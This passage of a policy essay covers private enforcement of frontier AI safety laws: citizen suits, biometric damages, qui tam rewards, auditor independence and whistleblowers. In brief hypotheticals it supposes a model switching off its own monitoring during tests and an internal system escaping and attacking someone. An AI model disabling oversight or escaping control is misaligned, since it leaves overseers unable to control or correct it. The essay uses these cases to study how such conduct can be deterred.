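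A more serious objection to suits over promised tests is that if anyone can sue over a broken promise, a company's lawyers will remove every specific promise from its framework. A developer that now says it will run a named test before each release might say only that it "evaluates risks as appropriate". The legislature can prevent this by requiring each framework to state at least which kinds of test the developer will run, when it will run them, and which executive is responsible.

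**Keeping secrets**

A plaintiff needs some evidence to bring a suit, and most of it is inside the company. The Clean Water Act addresses this problem with public pollution reports. Similarly, the law could require AI developers to keep a public register of when each required test and audit took place and who carried it out, but not the results. A missing entry would justify a suit without revealing anything useful to a thief or a weapon maker.

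If the developer says the test took place and the register is wrong, the court can appoint an independent expert to inspect the records at the company. The expert would answer a narrow question, such as whether the test ended before the release date. Model weights and dangerous test results would stay there, and the plaintiffs themselves would see only the answer. Their lawyers might need to see more, under a court order that forbids them to share it.

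Courts should make a company explain exactly what disclosure would harm. xAI did not do this when it challenged California's law on training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge who refused to suspend the law in March 2026 criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". That ruling was preliminary and concerned only summaries of training data, so it offers little guidance on test logs, which deserve more protection.

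**Rivals in disguise**

A competitor could gain a lot from a suit that delays a rival's release. If a week's delay is worth $50 million to the competitor and a suit costs $2 million, even a 5 percent chance of success makes the suit worth filing. The statute should bar frontier developers, their affiliates and anyone acting for them from suing. Rivals often know about each other's shortcuts, but they can report them to the attorney general.

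A rival could still pay a non-profit group to sue, so plaintiffs should have to tell the court who funds the case. Disclosure will be awkward for some honest groups. For instance, if the non-profit associated with Public First sued another developer, that developer would certainly mention Anthropic's gift. A judge can decide whether a donor controls the suit or only supports the group's general work.

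Making it hard to delay a release through a citizen suit would help more. Under the draft, a citizen can obtain a penalty and the missing document, test or audit, but only the attorney general can ask the court to halt a release. This gives up some protection in an emergency, when officials may fail to act, but it removes most of a rival's reason to fund a suit.

**Does state law avoid Article II?**

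State citizen suits mostly avoid the Article II problem, because Article II concerns the President's power to carry out federal law. If California lets its residents enforce a California statute in state court, they take none of that power from the President. A state constitution may similarly protect the powers of the governor or attorney general, so the drafters would have to check it.

California already has a law of this type. Under Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, a private person can sue a business that exposes people to certain toxic chemicals without a warning. The plaintiff must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if a public prosecutor is already pursuing the violation diligently. In a case about a missing warning, the plaintiff must also certify that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts. An AI law could require the same certification.

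A state-law suit would have other weaknesses. Congress could preempt the statute, and a developer could argue that compliance conflicts with its federal contracts. The Justice Department could also repeat its security argument in another form, since several frontier developers supply the military. A state statute would also be less useful when the state itself is lenient than when the federal government is. In Southaven, the NAACP needed federal law because Mississippi had accepted xAI's position.

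For the same reason, the state's attorney general should not receive the veto that Brown denied the Justice Department. Officials will have good grounds to oppose some suits, for example because a public hearing would reveal a security flaw that the developer is still fixing. The attorney general could then ask the judge to pause or dismiss the case, giving reasons, in private if necessary. The judge should make the decision and publish as much of the reasoning as is safe.

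**One suit under the draft**

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test for biological risks done before every release. It releases a model on 1 March, and the public register shows no such test. A non-profit group gives notice on 10 March.

The developer might run the test on 5 April, 35 days late, and say the matter is closed. In federal court, it would have a good argument under *Steel Co.* if the group had not yet sued. Under the draft, the state court could still impose a penalty for the delay. If the early release gained the developer $20 million and the chance of being penalised was one in two, the penalty would have to be at least $40 million to offset the gain, or about $1.1 million for each day. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than the amount for one day.

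The attorney general might instead sue on 8 April, within the notice period, and propose to settle for $500,000. That would block the group's suit, but the group could join the attorney general's case and object that the developer had kept most of its gain. The attorney general would then have to explain the amount to a judge, who could refuse to approve it.

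## Damages suits and rewards for private enforcers

A citizen suit earns the plaintiff nothing, so few organisations can afford to bring one against a frontier developer. A legislature that wants more private enforcement can award damages to the people a violation affects or give whoever brings the case a share of what the state recovers.

### Fixed damages in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a fingerprint or a face scan. Because the harm from collecting a fingerprint without consent is hard to value, the Act sets minimum damages. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person who wins may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is greater. The company may also have to pay their legal fees and obey an injunction.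 Since *Rosenbach*, a plaintiff in state court doesn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

Facebook users sued under the Act in 2015 because the company scanned faces in photos to suggest whom to tag. Facebook settled for $650 million after the judge objected to a $550 million settlement. About 1.6 million of some 6.9 million eligible people filed claims, for at least $345 each. The settlement was less than a tenth of the $6.9 billion Facebook would have owed at $1,000 per eligible person. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion face templates. The suit is probably only part of the explanation, since Facebook had other reasons, including pressure from regulators.

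Texas has had a similar law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general did so until 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Facebook's parent, Meta, over the same kind of face scanning. The private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued seven years earlier, but Texas recovered more money, $1.4 billion, which is a decent argument for having both kinds of enforcer.

A suit against Clearview AI went less well. The company had copied photos from public websites to build a search engine for faces, and the plaintiffs included almost anyone whose face was online. Clearview couldn't pay them because it depended on investors and on government contracts that had dried up during the case, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore accepted a 23 percent stake in the company, which Biometric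 Update's *Clearview settles BIPA lawsuit, plaintiffs take 23% of company* values at about $52 million. The lawyers could take up to 39.1 percent of the stake, which would leave about $32 million, or 32 cents each if 100 million people shared it.

The Clearview settlement resembled Coffee's equity fine. It gave a stake in the company to people whose photos Clearview had taken, so they stood to gain if it sold more face searches. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states objected that the deal included no injunction to stop the company from using the photos. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, threw out the approval, though it saw no inherent problem with the stake or the missing injunction. *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026)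 explains that the nationwide class and the groups from particular states had no separate representatives, although the deal paid some members far more than others.

### One scan or one person

The Illinois Act allows damages "for each violation" but didn't originally define a violation. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant where staff scanned a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and computers. She alleged that the chain hadn't asked for her consent until 2018. White Castle argued that her claim arose in 2008, with the first scan after the Act took effect, so she had sued too late. The Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) that every scan without consent creates a new claim.

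White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or almost $1.8 million per worker. The dissenting justices objected that workers would gain the most by saying nothing while the scans accumulated. They added that a company that sold someone's fingerprint would owe $5,000, while an employer that only used it as a password could owe hundreds of times as much. The majority answered that judges may award less than the maximum, and it asked the legislature to clarify its intent. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million.

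In August 2024 Illinois limited a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. If a company scans one million people without their consent twice a day for 250 working days, it scans each person 500 times, but each person can recover only once.

| Way of counting | At $1,000 (negligent) | At $5,000 (intentional or reckless) |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion |
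| Every person | $1 billion | $5 billion |

If the company also sent all the scans to an outside vendor without consent, that would be a second kind of violation, and the totals per person would double.

Counting damages per person seems the better rule even for someone who wants strong deterrence. No court would award $500 billion, so a company can learn little from that figure about what it will actually pay. An award of $1 billion is believable, grows with the number of people affected, and is still a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation. SB 53 lacks a counting rule like the one Illinois added.

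The amendment's text left open whether it applied to pending cases, but the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that it does. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, could have sought $7.5 million before the ruling and can now seek $5,000 for them. In *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) warn employers that Illinois's own courts could still decide otherwise, and that the limit doesn't expressly cover a failure to delete or protect the data.

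### A share of what the government recovers

In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues in the government's name for a share of any money recovered. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers cheating the Union army. Under the act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

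A case goes through these steps:

1. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the defendant, and gives the Justice Department the evidence.
2. The department investigates. The seal lasts 60 days by law, but judges often extend it, sometimes for years.
3. The department takes over the case, leaves it to the whistleblower or moves to dismiss it. It can dismiss over the whistleblower's objection, provided the whistleblower gets the chance of a hearing.
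4. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department took over, and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't.

The seal would be useful in AI cases because a complaint may describe how to make a model do something dangerous. But a model that fails a safety test shouldn't stay in use for two years while lawyers investigate in secret, so an AI version would need to let the department warn a safety regulator at once.

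Rewards bring in many cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record total of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for the year to September 2025, the latest available, including more than $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, while the government opened 401 investigations. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Without that judgment, the total would be about $5.2 billion, less than the $6.1 billion that National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High* (2026) gives for 2014. Recoveries also don't show how much fraud the False Claims Act prevented, since they measure only fraud that was caught.

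The Act, like citizen suits, faces a challenge under Article II of the Constitution. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued a medical group and others in 2019 over alleged Medicare fraud. A trial judge dismissed her case in 2024, ruling that a whistleblower who sues for the government is a federal officer and that nobody had properly appointed her. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit unanimously rejected that reasoning, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the Act gives the President's executive power to private people.

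For now, whistleblowers everywhere can still pursue cases that the government has declined, according to Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) count four other federal appeals courts that consider the Act constitutional. The Supreme Court is harder to predict. Seyfarth reports that three of its justices have signalled that it should take up the question. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* says Janssen has raised the same objections in its appeal, so almost a quarter of the record total could depend on whether the provisions are constitutional.

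The government's power to dismiss whistleblowers' suits makes the False Claims Act easier to defend in court than the Clean Air Act's citizen suit, but also a weaker safeguard against capture. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could lawfully dismiss a whistleblower's suit, which Judge Brown stopped the government from doing to the NAACP's suit.

### California's mixed model

Under California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, an employee who first notifies the state can sue for the civil penalties that the state could have collected for breaches of labour law, including breaches against co-workers. The state originally kept 75 percent of the penalties and the affected employees got the rest. The Act would be easier to adapt to AI safety than the False Claims Act, because it doesn't require the employer to have cheated the government.

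In 2024 business groups had a measure ready for the November ballot that would have replaced the Act. They withdrew it when the legislature passed a compromise, which raised the employees' share of penalties to 35 percent and let courts order employers to change their practices. In return, plaintiffs can generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves, and penalties are capped for employers that take all reasonable steps to comply. The cap is 15 percent of the normal amount if the employer took those steps before it received notice, and 30 percent if it takes them within 60 days afterwards. Employers with fewer than 100 workers can also send the state's labour agency a confidential plan to correct the alleged violations.

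An employer that broke a rule for 1,000 workers in each of 26 pay periods would normally owe $2.6 million, at $100 per worker per pay period. The penalty would be at most $390,000 if the employer had prepared before the notice, and at most $780,000 if it acted afterwards. This large discount gives companies a good reason to check their payroll before anyone complains. The reform is too recent to tell whether they do.

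### The case against paying private enforcers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen argue in detail against private enforcement of AI rules. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, and their examples favor companies, but several of the problems they describe are real.

Critics object most to suits by people who have suffered no harm. One woman filed more than 600 suits over accessibility information on the websites of hotels where she had no plan to stay. Illinois had nine biometric privacy cases in the year before *Rosenbach*, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the next. Those counts show that the ruling made suing much more attractive, but not that the suits lacked merit. If Cothron was right, White Castle had ignored the law for a decade. A rule meant to prevent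 a catastrophe would also be useless if nobody could sue until someone was injured. A legislature can still reserve damages for people with a definite link to the violation, such as customers who received a false safety statement.

Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study that found an average payout in Illinois class actions of $506 for a plaintiff and $11.5 million for the lawyers. This compares one person's payout with the lawyers' fee for a whole case. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund. Clearview is a better example for the critics, but a statute could cap the lawyers' percentage.

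Their argument about settlements is stronger. Suppose a developer has a 95 percent chance of winning a case, but would owe $1 billion if it lost and must spend $10 million on its defence. Its expected cost is $60 million, so it would rationally pay almost that much to settle a claim that will probably fail. Capping damages at $50 million would cut the expected cost to $12.5 million. A cap doesn't reduce the $10 million in legal costs, so the law should also let a judge dismiss weak claims before the expensive exchange of documents begins. An official could screen complaints first, but a captured official would reject good ones too, so it is safer for the official to advise the judge and leave the decision to the court.

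When many plaintiffs sue, courts can interpret the same law differently. Federal trial judges disagreed for over a year about whether the Illinois amendment covered old cases, and state courts may yet disagree with the Seventh Circuit. Goldberg and Hansen prefer settlements with officials, from which a whole industry can learn what the law requires. A legislature can also make the rules clear while allowing private suits if it defines violations precisely, sends all cases to one court and protects companies that follow the attorney general's published guidance.

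The cost of defending a suit hurts small firms most, and exempting them with a size threshold works well. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that would have let people sue only data brokers and companies holding data on at least 100,000 residents, and the right to sue would have expired after two years. The governor vetoed it, partly because small businesses feared it. Most duties in the state frontier AI laws already apply only above a revenue threshold, so concern for small firms is a weak objection to suits over those duties.

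Giving developers a chance to correct a violation before they are sued is useful for paperwork problems, such as a missing signature or a late publication. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75 percent of companies complied after his office sent them a notice under the state's privacy law. In Illinois, *HB5374* (Durkin) proposed requiring 30 days' written notice before a suit under the state's biometric privacy act, but the present Act has no such rule. The chance to correct shouldn't extend to concealment, because a developer that can avoid a suit by publishing a hidden test result after it is caught loses nothing by hiding it.

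### A hidden test result

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new model switches off its own monitoring in 12 of 200 test runs, and a manager leaves this out of the published report. The model has caused no harm so far. One million people subscribe to it at $20 a month, and a federal agency pays $40 million for a version under a contract that requires the developer to disclose failed safety tests.

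The subscribers' only loss so far is money spent on a product they might not have bought. Refunding one month would cost the developer $20 million. Subscribers would struggle to get that refund, since New York and Illinois rule out private suits under their frontier AI laws. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* explains that plaintiffs can try to sue over a breach of laws like these under a general consumer statute, with mixed success, and that such cases often fail because nobody can calculate a loss. The firm also advises companies to use arbitration agreements, which can keep customers out of court.

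A new statute could copy Illinois and give each subscriber $1,000, or $1 billion for a million subscribers. That would leave out the people in most danger, who may never have used the model. Paying $1,000 to everyone a dangerous model puts at risk could mean paying all 330 million Americans, for a total of $330 billion.

The bigger difficulty is evidence. A White Castle worker knows she scanned her finger and whether she signed a form, but a subscriber does not know that the test took place, so a damages suit could start only after a leak or an accident. If the developer gains $500 million by hiding the result and puts the chance of exposure at one in ten, even $1 billion in damages has an expected cost of only $100 million.

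The engineer who ran the test does have the evidence, and under the False Claims Act she would receive a share of what the developer owes, which might be enough to persuade someone to risk a career. The federal agency would be the injured party. If the model was worthless to the agency without the missing information, the loss is $40 million and the developer owes $120 million, of which she would get between $18 million and $36 million. If the agency would instead have paid $10 million less, the developer owes $30 million and she would get between $4.5 million and $9 million.

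But the Act applies in this example only because of the federal contract. It punishes lies told to get federal money, and most safety breaches involve no such lie.

| Breach | Does the False Claims Act reach it? |
|---|---|
| The developer hides a failed test that its federal contract makes it disclose | Probably, if officials would have cared |
| It knowingly breaks security rules in a federal contract, leaving model weights exposed | Probably; the Justice Department already pursues contractors over cybersecurity |
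| Officials learn of the failed test and keep paying | Probably not, because the omission seems not to have mattered to them |
| It misleads the public or hides an incident from California | No, unless the deception also helped it to get federal money |
| It runs a dangerous model only inside the company | No, for the same reason |
| Its staff make an honest mistake in a report to the agency | No, because the Act requires knowledge or recklessness |

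A state could close much of this gap by copying the Private Attorneys General Act and paying private enforcers a share of the civil penalty for any serious breach of its AI law. Under current penalties, that share would be too small. Thirty percent of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $300,000, which is not much for an engineer whose shares in the company may be worth millions. If an adequate penalty were $2 billion, as it might need to be, the same percentage would be $600 million, far more than is needed to persuade anyone to come forward. The statute could guarantee a minimum reward of a few million dollars and cap it at perhaps $20 million. It should also reduce the reward for an engineer who waits while the violation grows, because the dissenting justices in *Cothron* feared this kind of delay.

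## Protecting enforcement from capture: public-interest groups, auditors, whistleblowers and limits on discretion

An engineer who reports a test result her employer hid risks her career for nothing if the official who reads her report has already decided not to act against the company. Some safeguards let outsiders see the same information as the official and act on it, while others make the official's inaction harder to hide.

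### A third party at the table

The usual precautions against capture are to rotate inspectors, have one agency oversee several industries, and write detailed rules that leave officials little choice. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these precautions also prevent cooperation. A firm has less reason to be open with an inspector it will never meet again, or with one who must punish every technical breach.

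Their alternative is *tripartism*, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, can take part in their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where most Australian states had recently adopted something similar. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the report. If the inspector declines to prosecute or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case.

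A group with this role in overseeing a frontier developer would read the incident reports that state laws keep from the public. It would also attend the meeting where officials settle a repair plan, and could sue if the plan fell short of the statute. This would put it in a much stronger position than an ordinary plaintiff in a citizen suit, who lacks the documents at the start and may hear of a deal only after officials have made it. None of the three state frontier AI laws gives any group such a role.

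### How the group changes the bargain

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. A captured regulator gives weight w to the developer's interests and 1 − w to the public's. The payoffs in this example are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serves the rule's purpose | Developer 7, public 7 | Developer 0, public 10 |
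| Developer cheats | Developer 10, public 0 | Developer 6, public 6 |

If the developer serves the rule's purpose, flexibility is worth 7 to the regulator and strictness is worth 10(1 − w), so the regulator will be flexible only if w is above 0.3. If the developer cheats, flexibility is worth 10w and strictness is worth 6, so the regulator will tolerate the cheating if w is above 0.6.

Some sympathy for the industry is therefore useful. A regulator with little sympathy (w = 0.1) will demand every formality even from a developer that has already made its system safe, so the developer may as well cheat, and the total payoff is 12. With w = 0.4, the regulator leaves a good developer alone but punishes one that cheats, so the developer behaves well and the total is 14. With w = 0.7, the developer cheats, nobody stops it, and the total falls to 10. Ayres and Braithwaite call the beneficial kind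 of influence *efficient capture*. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the public gains.

Suppose lobbying has raised w to 0.7, but a public-interest group can sue. If the group can force strict treatment 80 percent of the time, a developer that cheats can expect 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 it would get by behaving well. If the group succeeds less than 75 percent of the time, cheating again has the higher expected payoff. A group that can afford only one lawsuit every three years would therefore change little. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism will not work if the weaker party has no power base or information of its own, and they want the state to pay for that party's technical advisers.

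The group can also punish the regulator, for example by publicising a violation that an official let pass. That may keep w from rising in the first place.

### Why rivals must be able to replace the group

A developer that can capture an agency can also try to capture a charity. Appointing a second watchdog to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then watch the second. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a solution from the economics of *contestable markets*, in which even a few dominant sellers keep prices low if a new competitor could easily enter. Other groups should be able to compete for the charity's seat, and its members should be able to vote out their representative.

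The public-interest group can be made up of businesses. Ayres and Braithwaite would accept car rental firms as a watchdog over car quality, because those firms know cars well and lose money on bad ones. Hospitals or insurers that rely on AI models might play the same role for frontier developers, although they may also want to stay on good terms with their suppliers.

Suppose a safety charity holds the seat and gets 60 percent of its budget from a foundation that owns shares in the developer. The developer skips its containment tests, and the charity accepts a repair plan with no outside check. If the plan is public, a rival group can point out that another developer had to accept outside checks for the same failure, and can ask for the seat. If the plan is secret, nobody can tell that the charity was lenient. It also matters who chooses the group that holds the seat, since a captured agency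 would reappoint this charity. Ayres and Braithwaite allow a council of public-interest groups to choose instead, which seems safer.

An overzealous group causes a different problem. Suppose the seat goes to a group that wants to end all frontier AI development and sues over every late form. It can't win more than the statute allows, because it must prove a breach to a judge just as the regulator would. But its suits can waste months of engineers' time, and the developer may stop volunteering information to the regulator. The developer and the regulator would then be back in the corner of the table where both are hostile. A court can discourage this by making a group pay for suits brought in bad faith, and a rival group with a better record can take over the seat.

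*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* fairly objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. An easily replaceable group may spend its time pleasing whoever controls the seat, and a developer could quietly fund several of the groups competing for it. Requiring all of them to disclose their donors would help, but would not reveal friendships or hopes of a job.

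Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle for frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of the group to see everything, which would be reckless with test results that could help someone build a weapon. The group could send a few vetted representatives, but then its members and rivals couldn't judge how well those representatives did. A reasonable compromise is to publish the terms of each deal, including what the developer promised, the deadline and who will check, but show the technical findings only to the vetted representatives. Rivals would still have only partial evidence to judge by, and every additional reader would make a leak more likely.

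### The Gujarat experiment

Outside auditors have technical skills and access to a company's records, but the company usually hires them and can replace them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

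The audit system already had strict formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants still chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

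The study covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

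Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings wrongly showed compliance.

The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so it did not come merely from hiring more honest auditors. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings.

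That last result probably depended on the regulator, because an honest audit would have given plants less reason to change if the regulator had ignored it. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once, and the harshest penalties went to plants far above the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

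The results are strong evidence against relying on rotation and the threat of losing a licence, since Gujarat already had both. They are weaker evidence about how well the new system would work for AI. Two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers, but there is no comparable standard method for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, so two competent, honest evaluators could disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the back-checker will find. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only on facts such as whether a test took place, how many runs it had and what the logs contain.

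### Who picks and pays AI auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but it lets them choose their own auditors. Under SB 315, as Akerman describes it, the developer hires an auditor with proven competence, and the two may not share a financial interest. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send copies to the state.

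California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would in its first draft have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from injury claims. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

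The most detailed plan for independence is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers would join later, and only for types of risk where the regulator had certified that enough competent ones existed.

| System | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Main check on the auditor |
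|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Back-checks of 20 percent of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No shared financial interest; signed report |
| California SB 813, as first drafted | Developer, among approved bodies | Developer | The state can withdraw approval |
| California AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | Enrolment and misconduct reports |
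| September 2026 pledges | Developer decides whom to admit | No law sets this | None in law |
| ARI's final phase | Developer picks one, government assigns another | Developer, through a fund run by the regulator | Government repeats some of the work; cap on income from any one developer |

Illinois bans auditors from sharing financial interests with developers, but the main conflict remains because an auditor still wants the developer to hire it again next year. The state could fix this within its current system by collecting the fees itself and assigning the auditors. It could also add back-checks, preferably by repeating a few randomly chosen tests from every audit. With perhaps a dozen developers, checking 20 percent of audits would cover only two or three a year.

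Unlike yearly auditors, embedded evaluators can see problems as they develop, but they also spend every day among the people they are judging. US bank supervisors have worked in the same conditions. In 2009 the economist David Beim interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for an internal review and found that examiners were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up. ARI wants a standing government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, but with rotating members. Evaluators who are there at a company's invitation are in an even weaker position, because the company can end the arrangement.

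Strict independence rules also exclude some of the best candidates, because many people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The trade group CCIA objected that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators, and urged the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to. If this shortage lasts until 2028, random assignment could give a developer an honest auditor who doesn't understand the system.

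### Certification in return for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes letting private regulators compete. A government commission would license several of them, and a developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In exchange, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer for damages in tort. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes and attacks someone. Nor would it cover claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could go ahead.

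Ball argues that private regulators could hire specialists, try new methods and adapt faster than an agency. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient one. He answers that if the commission revokes a negligent regulator's licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so careful developers would avoid a lax regulator.

Whether they would depends on how likely they think revocation is. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $50 million a year in tests and delays, and the legal protection is worth $1 billion. The threat outweighs the saving only if the chance of revocation is above 5 percent a year. But if the four largest developers all chose the same lenient regulator, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once. The developers would know that officials would hesitate to do that.

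A regulator that fears losing its largest customer has a weak incentive to be strict. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could choose their regulator by changing their charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the agency this way in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue, collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. The agency had other weaknesses too, so its failure can't be blamed only on competition between regulators.

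ARI's cap on a verifier's income from any one developer addresses this, but it is hard to apply in such a small market. If twelve developers each hired one verifier at equal fees, each verifier would need at least five clients to meet a 20 percent cap, so there could be only two verifiers. A looser cap would allow more verifiers to compete, but each could depend more on a single developer.

Ball's proposal would also bar some private lawsuits, so if the private regulator fails, fewer people can act in its place. ARI rejects any legal protection for developers that pass an examination. Ball considers a compromise in which courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but victims could prove otherwise. This would keep victims' suits as a safeguard, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

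### Whistleblowers

Employees may know of evidence that auditors miss because they don't know to ask for it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

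These provisions leave out contractors, outside advisers and most other staff. A network engineer who notices strange traffic from a test system may not count as a safety employee, even though she could be the first to see it escape. An evaluator embedded under the September 2026 pledges would normally work for another organization, so the Act wouldn't cover them either. A general California law protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government, but it helps less when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

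SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to journalists or to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Excluding journalists is defensible because a report could contain dangerous details, but there is no good reason to exclude that office. Illinois's SB 315 likewise forbids retaliation against "covered employees" and bans contracts that would stop them from reporting.

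The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors and former staff, protect reports of security weaknesses as well as illegal acts, and prevent employment contracts from waiving these rights. Like the other federal proposals on frontier AI, it has not become law. ARI's blueprint would usefully let a whistleblower's report trigger a special examination of the developer.

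Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may not be enough, since in a small industry they can keep their jobs and still lose friends and career prospects. Some US programmes therefore pay them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and the False Claims Act offers similar shares.

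In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where rewards are often available because the government is a major customer, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study found no sign that rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

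Whistleblower rewards can overwhelm a small office with tips. The SEC received about 25,000 in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A state AI office with a handful of staff would need a way to set such reports aside quickly.

Leaks are the more serious danger. An employee who copies a whole archive to prove one point could expose model weights or instructions for an attack. A statute can reduce this risk by protecting an employee who takes only what is reasonably needed to show the violation, and by giving the enforcer a secure place to inspect the rest. The statute shouldn't require perfect judgement, because a company could then always point to some document the employee didn't need to take.

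### Money, staff and meetings

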